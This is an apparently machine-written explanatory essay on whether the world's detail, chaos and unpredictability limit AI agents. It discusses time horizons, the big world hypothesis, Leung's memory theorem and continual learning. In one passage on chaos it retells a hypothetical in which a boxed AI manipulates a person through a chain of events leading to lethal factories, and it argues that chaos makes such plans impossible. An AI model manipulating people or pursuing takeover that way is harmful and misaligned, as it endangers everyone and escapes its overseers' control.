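# Is the world too detailed for AI to reason about? The argument, the evidence from AI agents, and the prospects for general AI

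## What the claim says

General artificial intelligence (general AI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, at least as well as they do it. One family of arguments against it rests on the claim that the real world is so detailed that AI systems cannot reason or plan well in it, however capable they look on tests. Some people who make this claim conclude that general AI is impossible, others only that it will be limited, or far off, or good at some kinds of work and poor at others. They also cite different facts in support, including the size of the world, its unpredictability, the computation that planning takes, knowledge that nobody has written down, and the length and messiness of real work.

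People in these debates often cite John Salvatier's *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017), which never mentions AI. Salvatier describes the building work he did for his father as a teenager, and his main example is a flight of basement stairs. The plan is short. Two long parallel boards carry the stairs, shorter boards make the steps, and an angle bracket on each side holds up each step.

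The builder then draws lines on the long boards to show where the brackets go, and finds that a board that looked straight is not, because sawmills cut lumber while it is wet and it warps as it dries. He fetches straighter boards from the store, redraws the lines and screws in the brackets. The screws go in at a slight slant and pull the brackets crooked. Drilling guide holes first would have prevented this, but new screws would now follow the old holes, so he has to move the brackets an inch or so. And if the screws that hold the steps are longer than two inches, their points come up through the wood, where someone could step on them.

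None of these facts appears in the plan, and each changes what the builder should do next. A first-time builder could hardly have listed them in advance. Salvatier stresses that important details are invisible to people until they notice them, and then seem so obvious that people forget they ever had to learn them. Early researchers used thermometers filled with brandy and other liquors, and even considered them as a standard, until the Swiss physicist Jean-André De Luc showed in the 18th century how unevenly alcohol expands when heated. People may miss important details in the same way when they judge AI. The blog post *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* compares new AI models to video-game graphics, which looked real to players each year until the next year's graphics made them look like cartoons.

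Salvatier and his father argued over how to mark the cut at the end of a long board. Salvatier wanted to calculate the angle with trigonometry. His father wanted to trace it, which works better on real lumber because the calculation assumes a straight board, while a traced line fits the board as it is. A mathematics teacher commenting on Salvatier's essay worked out one way to trace it, by standing a square-ended offcut on the floor beside the board and copying its edge. The father did not need to know how the wood bent. An agent that can interact directly with the thing it is working on may not need to represent it in full, which is a first reason to doubt that a limited mind must fail in a detailed world.

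### The argument in premises

Salvatier meant his lesson for people, who get stuck but eventually build the stairs. Turning it into an argument about AI requires extra premises and a few terms.

A *language model* is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training it to predict the next word in a large amount of text. An *agent* is a system that observes, acts and observes again in pursuit of a goal. Most current AI agents are language models with tools. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it combines a model with a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of acting and observing. For example, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the output is added to the model's next input. *Scaling* means improving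 models by adding computing power, data and parameters. Scaling laws are formulas for how prediction error falls as these grow.

A *world model* is whatever inside a system lets it predict the results of an action. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a chess program that he and two classmates wrote at university. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored each resulting position by counting pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook), and worked backwards to the best first move, assuming each side would choose well. The rules of chess gave the program a complete world model because they cover everything that can happen on the board, whereas nobody has a complete model of a staircase, let alone a company or a war.

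With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The world holds far more detail than any agent can represent.
2. Acting well in open-ended situations depends on that detail.
3. AI systems cannot obtain the detail that matters, or cannot compute with it.
4. More scale does not change this.

Therefore AI systems will not act well in open-ended situations, and general AI is impossible, or capped, or delayed, or uneven.

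It is hard to deny that the world contains more detail than any agent can represent, and researchers who work on the "big world hypothesis" start from a similar assumption. But people have the same limitation and can still do skilled work such as carpentry. The case against AI in particular therefore has to show that there are things AI systems cannot obtain or compute, and that scale does not help.

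The premise about obtaining and computing combines two different complaints, and an argument that shifts between them can look stronger than either. The first is that the necessary facts are hard to obtain. Gautam Mukunda makes this complaint in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). He argues that mathematics, coding and weather forecasting suit AI because they offer plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Curing cancer does not, because it takes experiments on living systems that need years to respond. A cleverer researcher might pick better experiments but would still have to wait for the results. The second complaint, about computing, is that a system could have every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what to do, because the possible consequences branch too fast or small errors grow too large. More sensors would help with the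 first problem but not the second.

Mukunda criticizes the slogan "Scale is all you need," which he credits to Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute as a summary of the industry's view. This part of his argument is a prediction that people can test on newer and larger models, so a critic who saw an AI fail at something in 2023 has to check whether AI still fails at it.

### Three things called detail

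The word "detail" can change meaning from one premise to the next. It can mean every fact, down to the grain of every board. It can mean what remains after those facts are compressed by finding a short rule that generates many of them. Or it can mean the facts that would change which action is best if they were different.

Venkatesh Rao discussed compression in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, a February 2024 reply to Salvatier. He pointed to a video of a stormy sea off a rocky coast, made without a camera or AI. A fragment of graphics code short enough for a 280-character tweet produced the whole scene, largely by adding up waves of eighteen sizes, each 70 percent as large as the one before. Rao suggested that the video may hold no more information than the code, though he conceded that the fragment calls on library code stored elsewhere, which makes the true description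 longer. A reader of Salvatier's essay had a similar experience with the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical shape that shows new structure at every magnification but comes from a very simple algorithm.

So a system may need to store much less than the apparent richness of the world suggests. An agent that learns a rule can generate the details it covers without storing them, and finding such rules is a large part of what training does to a language model. Rao nonetheless answered his title question "No, but it's kinda complicated", and the staircase suggests one reason to agree with him, which is that compression removes much of the world's detail but leaves the particulars of each case. His code draws a sea, but it can't predict where the next wave will break on a given boat. The rule "lumber warps as it dries" covers every board in the store, but somebody still has to look at a particular board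 to see which way it bends.

Most of those details do not matter either. The colour of the wood and the pattern of its grain do not affect where the builder should cut. The bend matters to a builder who calculates the cut, but one who traces it does not need to know how large the bend is. Which facts are relevant therefore depends on the agent's goal and the methods available to it. Engineers have used this for decades in hierarchical planning, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes as a way to handle complex goals by treating each part at a suitable level of abstraction. A planner first decides that the boards need cutting, and works out how to cut them only when it reaches that step.

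The argument is weakest where it moves from one sense to another. No agent can represent all the facts, but acting well depends only on the relevant ones, which may be few. Salvatier would reply that nobody knows beforehand which facts are relevant, and that harder projects have more of them. That is a serious point, and it means the dispute is about finding the relevant facts in time and has little to do with how many facts the world contains.

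### How a time horizon is computed

Researchers testing claims about AI agents often measure how demanding a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated rate, usually half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Skilled people attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes about an hour. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster takes eight hours. By March 2026, the collection had grown to about 230 tasks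 in about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

An agent then attempts each task several times. The researchers count every run as a success or a failure, and where a task yields a graded score they set the pass mark by human performance. Finally they fit a curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the formula to an agent's results gives its $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula becomes $p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$. A hypothetical agent with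 $h$ at two hours and $\beta$ at 1 would succeed on 20 percent of eight-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 percent time horizon would be half an hour.

As one of the method's designers explains for METR (2026), a two-hour horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long it works alone, and the agent usually finishes much faster. An agent with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours, because the people whose times set the scale come to each task without background, like a new hire, and METR designs most of the tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The main reservation for the argument from detail is that the writer of a self-contained task has already selected the relevant facts for the instructions, and that selection is part of what the sceptics say AI cannot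 do.

### Four readings of the conclusion

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general AI is impossible. They say the only way to build it is to emulate the human nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They claim that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the nervous system. They compare the goal to a perpetual motion machine, and they hold that machines can't reach even the general intelligence of a crow.

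Landgrebe and Smith also make a companion argument about the world instead of the brain. As Jonathan Simon reconstructs it in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the environment contains systems that no computer can adequately model, people cope with them anyway, and a computer could cope only by modelling them, so brains are not computers. Simon replies that "cope" has two senses. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models, then people do not cope, because storms and markets often surprise them. If it means something weaker, such as getting by, then a computer might also get by without adequate models. This reply works even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the limits of modelling.

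An AI that did most human cognitive work would refute the impossibility reading. Weaker evidence can also count against it, especially a system that does well at open-ended tasks without emulating a brain, because the argument depends on emulation being the only route. Landgrebe and Smith also devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master human language, including a section on why conversation machines "are doomed to fail". Language models already count against both this claim and the impossibility reading, because they can hold long conversations on almost any subject and were not built as copies of a nervous system.

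On the **capped** reading, AI keeps improving up to some ceiling that detail imposes. Lee expected performance on many tasks to level off around the human level because systems would reach the frontier of what people know, just as a physics student who has read twenty good textbooks gains little from another 180. Mukunda expects diminishing returns because people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest, and it is less useful on the problems that remain. Both arguments require a low ceiling. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that prediction can have real limits that humans are nowhere near. Steady gains well beyond the best people would be evidence against a cap. Mukunda himself reports one such result, OpenAI's solution in 88 hours of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians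 had been unable to answer since the 1930s. This result is hard to reconcile with a general plateau at the frontier of human knowledge. It doesn't refute Mukunda's version, because he lists mathematics among the subjects that suit AI. Similar gains in a field with slow and noisy feedback would be needed to do that.

The **delayed** reading is that AI will become general, but the world will slow it down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of this view about AI's effects. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) highlights his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" as a reminder of physical bottlenecks. Yet Amodei also predicts, as Mukunda notes, that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Slow experiments can limit what a general AI achieves without delaying its arrival, so anyone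 who predicts a delay should specify which of the two they mean. They should also specify how long the delay will last, because otherwise no observation could count against the claim. A delay in arrival could be tested by how soon agents manage messy tasks after they manage tidy ones of the same length. A short gap would count against the claim, while a gap of several years, or one that widened with each generation of models, would support it.

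The **uneven** reading is the most modest. Lee predicted many AIs with different strengths and weaknesses, because knowing French literature does not help anyone design a rocket, and much valuable knowledge is in private databases and people's heads. Someone can accept this and still expect general AI eventually, once the weakest abilities catch up. Convergence would count against this reading, for instance if time horizons in software, office work and physical tasks became more similar, or if a single model became good at work that depends on many local details without special training for each workplace.

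## Whether a small agent can act well in a larger world

The most careful versions of the first premise, that the world holds more detail than any agent can represent, come from people trying to build general AI. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning, set out the premise as the "big world hypothesis". In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that meet tasks they never trained for, quotes their definition. In many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", so it can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the best action for every state, and it has to make "sound decisions using its limited understanding of the environment". Javed had put the point more sharply in a 2023 talk, where he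 argued, according to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), that on many problems an agent could not represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, even with unlimited data.

Javed and Sutton argue that building a bigger agent does not solve the problem, because the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. Better computers come with sharper sensors, which produce more data to explain. A week of output from today's smartphone cameras can exceed all the data used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Better computers also make the other agents in the world more capable, and so harder to simulate. A program simulating a game of Go against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as nearly random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, it has to reproduce AlphaZero's complicated policy.

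They set this against the view that real problems have simple solutions, which an oversized model, one with more parameters than the problem needs, can find. (A bolder relative is the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.)

The point about sensors is the weaker of the two reasons, since most of the detail a sharper sensor adds changes no decision, like the grain of the builder's boards. Clever opponents are a more serious problem, because a stronger player changes which move is best. The same is true of competitors in a market and attackers probing a computer system. But an agent can often do well without simulating its opponent. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it beats players it has no model of.

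The distinction between small and large worlds is older than AI. The statistician Leonard Savage called a world small if a person can list the possible states and consequences before acting, and large if nobody can. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) quotes his remark that a person is free to look before leaping "when the world is sufficiently small". Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, coined the term "bounded rationality" for how people choose when they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. They look until they find one that is good enough. Simon also described a simple ant that gets home across a beach by a complicated path, which is complicated because the beach is. *From Simon's ant to machine learning, a parable* compares people to the ant, since even a person is simple compared with the world.

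### Counting the states

A control room with 300 switches, each on or off, has $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A hypothetical language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, or two terabytes. If each bit stored a yes-or-no answer for one combination, the model could cover every combination in a room with 43 switches. Doubling the model would add one switch, and a model a thousand times larger would reach only 53.

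Growth in computing power will therefore never be enough for an agent that relies on a table, but few agents need one. For example, if an alarm should sound whenever more than half of the 300 switches are off, the agent only has to count the switches that are off, and a number between 0 and 300 fits in nine bits.

Short rules like this are rare among all possible rules. There are only $2^k$ descriptions that are $k$ bits long, but $2^{2^{300}}$ ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination of switches, so almost every assignment has no description much shorter than the full table. If a coin toss had fixed the right answer for each combination, no small agent could do well, whereas a very small agent could do perfectly if the right answers followed from a short rule. Both worlds have the same number of states, so we can't tell from that number which kind we live in.

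### Leung's threshold

The economist Leung turns Savage's distinction into a theorem by defining the world's size relative to the agent. The world is in one of $N$ possible states, which never changes. In each period the agent guesses the state and then receives a noisy signal about it, but never learns whether the guess was right. An agent with unlimited memory that updated its probabilities correctly after each signal would eventually guess right every time.

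Leung models a decision maker with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with only $M$ memory states. Its current state is its only record of the past. One rule determines the next state when a signal arrives, and another assigns a guess to each state. Leung asks how well the best possible machine of this kind does in the long run.

Suppose the world has two possible states, equally likely, and each signal points to the true one two times in three. The best machine with two memory states guesses whatever the last signal pointed to, and is wrong a third of the time. A machine with three memory states can use the two end states for firm guesses and leave them only occasionally when a contrary signal arrives, so one misleading signal rarely changes its guess. Its error rate can then get arbitrarily close to a fifth.

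Now suppose there are three possible states of the world, all equally likely, and each signal points to the true state half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. A machine with three memory states that gives one to each possibility is right half the time. It does better, at 53 percent, if it ignores the third possibility and uses all its memory to tell the other two apart. It is then always wrong when the third is true, but right about 80 percent of the time otherwise. Leung proves that the best states to ignore are those that are unlikely, matter little, or are hard to tell from another state, and suggests that familiar human biases have this form. For example, a person who is sure of their own ability and blames every failure on a teammate has, in effect, stopped using memory on the possibility that they lack it.

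The main theorem describes what happens as the world and the memory both grow, with

$$N = \Theta(M^h),$$

which means that $N$ grows in proportion to $M$ raised to the power $h$. Leung assumes that the signals go on distinguishing the states, and that no single signal settles the question. If $h$ is below 1, memory outgrows the world and the loss, here the long-run share of wrong guesses by the best machine, falls to zero. If $h$ is 1 or more, the loss tends to $1 - \bar{p}_0$. Here $\bar{p}_0$ is the largest prior probability that a set of states can carry while being vanishingly small beside the memory. If one state has a prior probability of one half and the others share the rest evenly, the loss tends to one half. If the probability is spread over all the states, $\bar{p}_0$ is zero and the machine learns essentially nothing.

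Leung proves the favourable half by building a machine shaped like a star. It has one memory state at the centre and $N$ branches, each representing one guess and containing about $M/N$ memory states. A signal in favour of the current guess moves the machine one step outward. A contrary signal moves it one step back, but only with a small probability. Longer branches let the machine accumulate more evidence, so it is less likely to end up far out on a wrong branch. For a fixed world, the loss falls at least exponentially in $M/N$. The branches grow without limit when $h$ is below 1, but not when $h$ is 1 or more. No other design solves this problem, because a machine needs a chain of memory states to gather evidence for any guess it makes regularly, and it has enough states to do this for only a vanishing fraction of the possibilities.

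In these terms, the claim that the world always keeps pace with computing power means that $h$ is at least 1. Its plausibility depends on what Leung is counting. $N$ covers only states that call for different actions, and in the limit theorem a correct guess earns 1 while every other guess, however close, earns nothing. No action works tolerably well across many states. Salvatier's father did have an action that worked across many states, because tracing works however a board is bent, so all the possible bends count as one state.

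$M$ counts memory states, not bits. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ states, just as a world of $n$ independent yes-or-no facts has $2^n$, so $h$ is $n/b$. The threshold is where the number of relevant facts equals the number of bits in the agent's memory, and by this measure the room with 300 switches is a small world for an agent with 400 bits. That seems too easy because Leung places no limit on the size or complexity of the machine's rules. An agent needs only 300 bits to remember which of $2^{300}$ situations it is in, but it could need the impossible table to know what to do in each one. The theorem therefore concerns what a small agent can remember, and how much it can work out is a separate problem.

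What the agent stores also matters. If it stored the exact sequence of recent signals, with 100 possible signals and a million memory states it could recall only the last three. The star-shaped machine instead keeps a running tally of how strongly the evidence favours its current guess, and the $M/N$ bound on its loss does not depend on the number of possible signals. This is a further reason to discount the argument from sharper sensors. A better camera increases the number of possible signals, but the agent needs more memory of this kind only if the extra pixels reveal situations that call for new actions.

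### An agent inside its world

Leung's model allows $M$ to exceed $N$, so the decision maker could in principle be larger than the world. A real agent, however, is part of the world it acts in. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI safety, contrasts the two cases. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. To model everything, an agent inside its environment would have to model itself in every detail, and that part of the model alone would be as big as the agent.

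*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. It defines an environment that can run any computation and whose parts all change by the same local rule. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such an environment. Some of its cells receive inputs, others produce outputs, and the rest hold its internal state, which corresponds to the parameters of a neural network.

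A larger patch lets its agent do more, but the agent is constrained however large the patch is. A finite patch has a finite number of configurations, so it can't produce some patterns of behaviour, while the grid around it has no limit. The agent also generally can't observe the grid at its finest grain, because its inputs take up space. And it may fall behind events, because one step of its computation can take many steps of the grid.

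Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call *interactivity*. In simplified notation it is

$$I_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

$K$ is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The sequence here is everything the agent will observe and do over the next $T$ steps, and in the last term the program receives the agent's past as input. An agent that repeats one action for ever has almost no interactivity, because a tiny program can produce its future without using its past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also has almost none, because its past does not help to predict its future. High interactivity requires complicated behaviour that follows from experience. The highest interactivity an agent can reach provably rises with its capacity.

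No program can compute $K$ in general, so the paper uses prediction errors instead. One predictor keeps learning from the agent's behaviour while a frozen copy does not, and interactivity becomes the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learner's. The paper then proves that an agent trying to maximise interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Part of the proof is immediate, because a predictor that has stopped learning is identical to its frozen copy, so the difference is zero. The goal therefore requires the agent to keep learning for ever. An agent with some other goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, might lose little by stopping.

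The experiment had no outside world. The agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and had to choose its next action so that a predictor that kept learning could anticipate it but a frozen one could not. The experiment compared deep linear networks, whose many layers only multiply and add, with deep networks that also contain a simple nonlinear step. The linear networks maintained their interactivity by producing slowly shifting waves of actions, and deeper ones scored much higher. The nonlinear network collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

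The experiment is weak evidence about how well a network would act in a detailed world, because its agent had no task and nothing outside itself to learn about. Language models are deep nonlinear networks, like those that collapsed here. The linear networks did better, but a language model couldn't be built from them, since however many layers they have, they can only compute what a single layer could. The experiment is still useful for people designing methods of continual learning. The collapse resembles loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things.

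### Acting on a rough model

An agent that is small beside its world has to approximate and choose what to remember. It may also have to keep learning during use (*continual learning*). *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions two common motives for this, that the world changes unpredictably and that the world is big. For a small agent the two are hard to tell apart. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) says the world appears "complex and non-stationary" to an agent of bounded capacity. For example, a courier who can remember the streets of only one district has to learn a new map with every change of district, even if the streets themselves stay the same.

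Such an agent can still act well. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the thesis that quotes Javed and Sutton, describes an agent that controlled the heating and ventilation of three simulated buildings for a year. With no earlier data and no simulator to practise in, it explored each building for three hours and then updated its model once a day. In a mixed-use building in Athens, with 37 sensor readings and 12 controls, it cut emissions by 31 percent compared with a standard fixed-rule controller. Another agent that had practised for ten simulated years in the same building emitted only about 2.5 percent less. Yet the first agent's model of the building was poor at the start, since in a separate test its predictions became noticeably better than chance only after 72 hours of exploring.

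In the other two buildings, the standard controller produced the lowest emissions, though it has no model of the building and does not learn. Heating is far simpler than running a company, and the buildings were simulated. Still, a rough model with daily corrections was enough in one building, and a few fixed rules were enough in the other two. Even in this simple setting, being unable to represent the world did not prevent an agent from acting well in it.

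The researchers behind the hypothesis do not draw that inference either. They treat a big world as a reason to change how AI learns. Javed concluded in his talk that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are a promising way to handle big worlds. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a programme from the same circle, aims to create long-lived agents that "interact with a vastly more complex world" and learn to predict and control what they sense.

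### People are small too

Carpenters are also small compared with the world, and they still build stairs. If smallness alone prevented an agent from acting well, nobody could act well. This parity objection defeats every version of the argument that depends only on size.

Nobody has mastered the world as a whole, and people manage largely by specialising. The blog post *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, written after a talk by Sutton at MIT, applies this idea to Chinese teenagers who give up most of their ordinary schooling to train for mathematics olympiads. They become superb at mathematics but sacrifice everything else, which is an example of Leung's optimal ignorance. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore often one competent person in one job.

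Sceptics reasonably reply that people keep learning on the job. Salvatier knew very little about stairs when he started, and he learned by working with the wood. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for custom training environments to teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, all this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, general AI is not imminent.

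The first half of the dilemma is too strong. People spend many years at school before their first job, and that schooling helps them learn the job quickly, so training in advance and learning on the job can support each other. The second half is harder to dismiss. A model might get by on broad preparation, much as an experienced office worker can find the right menu in an unfamiliar program. But it can't learn in advance which customer of a particular firm always pays late. To use that sort of unwritten knowledge, an agent has to be able to learn it on the job and remember it afterward.

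A direct test would be to leave an agent in one workplace for six months and then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model on the same work. We would expect a new employee to improve in that time. If the experienced agent did no better than the copy, the sceptics would have found a real difference between people and AI that is unrelated to the size of either.

### Continual learning in 2026

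Language models are usually released in a way that prevents them from learning as humans do. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once developers freeze the model's parameters, called weights, conversations with users do not change them. Telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and many researchers regard this inability to learn from use as a major obstacle to general AI, perhaps the biggest.

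Developers freeze a model's weights partly as a precaution. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could train a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it lose much of what it had learned in its original training. Constant changes would also undermine safety testing, because people would no longer be using the model that the developers had evaluated.

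A frozen model can still adapt while it works, because its answers depend on the text in front of it as well as on its weights. Within a session it can read a firm's documents, try something, see the error message and try again. It needs notes to carry anything into the next session. Many systems now let a model write notes, or have it summarise its work when the text grows too long to take in at once and continue from the summary. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* treats both as the same operation, in which a model compresses information for a later instance of itself. It forecast that better notes, and better use of them, would make this modest form of continual learning "quite useful" during 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough.

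Leung's result suggests why the quality of the notes should matter so much. A full transcript, like the memory that stores every signal word for word, fills up with things that will never affect a decision. A good note records what would change the next action, but even a perfect note is useless if the model doesn't look it up. Notes seem well suited to facts, such as the name of the customer who pays late. It is less clear that they can carry a skill such as carpentry, which people learn through practice and can hardly write down.

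Changing the weights during use would be closer to what people do. Another forum post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, argues from recent research that this may come sooner than most people assume, if the new techniques still work at scale. The main technical difficulty is that a network trained on new material tends to forget some of the old.

Outside language models, continual learning methods that limit forgetting are already useful in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports on data from the engineering company Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years while older ones stayed in production. A model that predicts maintenance therefore had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the others, and the machines generate too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch.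 The continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives that included ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. The maintenance model is a small agent that copes with a stream of detail it cannot store. But the 25 configurations are variations on a single job, and a language model that learned in the same way would have to retain what it learned across thousands of different jobs.

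## Whether chaos and complexity put the world beyond prediction

A large world can be easy to predict. If nobody touches the 300 switches in the control room, tomorrow's combination will be the same as today's. Four numbers (two angles and two speeds) completely describe the state of a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, yet nobody can predict where it will be after enough swings. Unpredictability is therefore a separate reason to claim that AI cannot plan well in the real world, and a bigger memory does not overcome it.

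In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. Such an intellect would need exact knowledge, but every real instrument has some error. In many systems, a small error about the present produces only a small error about the future. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two futures that begin almost identically soon differ greatly. This can happen even in a system with no randomness.

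### The forecast horizon

If an error starts at size $\delta_0$ and grows exponentially at a rate $\lambda$, it reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$, after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

$T$ is the forecast horizon. The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and $1/\lambda$, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Better instruments reduce $\delta_0$, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of $\delta_0$, so it grows far more slowly than the precision.

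Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperatures to within a tenth of a degree and can tolerate an error of three degrees can let the error grow thirtyfold. That is about five doublings, or ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely allows ten more doublings, because $2^{10}$ is about a thousand, and extends the forecast by about twenty days. Another twenty days would require another thousandfold improvement.

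Small errors matter more in pinball. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table (Heninger, 2023). After twelve bounces, an initial error the size of an atom is as large as a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would make only four more bounces predictable, and quantum uncertainty prevents measurements much more precise than the size of an atom.

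The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, and an error about a single thundercloud can double within hours, so the twenty days in the example is an overestimate. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who did most to found modern chaos theory, argued in 1969 that for this reason there may be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however precise the measurements become.

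### Low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, applied these facts to a hypothetical AI with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. They argue that some tasks have a low ceiling, meaning that even the best possible performance is not very good, which challenges the common assumption that such an AI would far outperform humans at nearly everything. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess programs have beaten the best humans since 1997, which shows that people had been well short of the ceiling. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns, and greater intelligence does not help.

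Weather is their main natural example. They say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on the historical climate of the place does better. To see why, suppose the temperature on a given date varies around its long-run average with variance $\sigma^2$. Someone who always predicts the average has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. A simulation run too far ahead still produces realistic temperatures, but they are unrelated to the real ones. Its variance adds to the real variance, so the mean squared error doubles to $2\sigma^2$.

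The argument rules out one kind of story about AI. In AI Impacts' version, someone talks to an AI locked in a box, and one of its remarks changes the person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would depend on something chaotic at several points. AI Impacts adds that few people's views about AI rest on stories like this.

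The argument's effect on ordinary plans is less clear. Heninger and Johnson accept that people are far below the best possible performance on many tasks, and that intelligence still helps with chaotic systems. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. This supports the view that detail limits what AI can do, but only for tasks that depend on a detailed forecast beyond the prediction horizon.

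### Acting without a forecast

Readers who replied to the post mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed what follows from it. One pointed out that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it but mainly by preparing for whatever comes. A farmer can build a drainage ditch without knowing which week the flood will arrive. The same reader observed that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. Another said that anyone with a trustworthy, very capable AI would ask it for plans that work without predictions of unpredictable things, not for the predictions themselves.

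This is a good reply. Feedback can make a long forecast unnecessary, just as tracing a cut makes it unnecessary to calculate it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum. Nobody can predict for long how it will swing freely, but shaking its support at a high frequency holds it upright, which makes its position easy to predict.

However, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that a controller has to push on the system in the same way as the disturbances do and correct each deviation before it grows too large. Someone trying to steer the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the seeding every day. Another reader had argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others replied that this works only for as long as the pushing continues, and that a rival who reacts faster can cancel the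 pushes. So an agent can replace prediction with control where it can keep observing and acting, as a pinball player can, but not after a single irreversible choice, such as where to build a dam.

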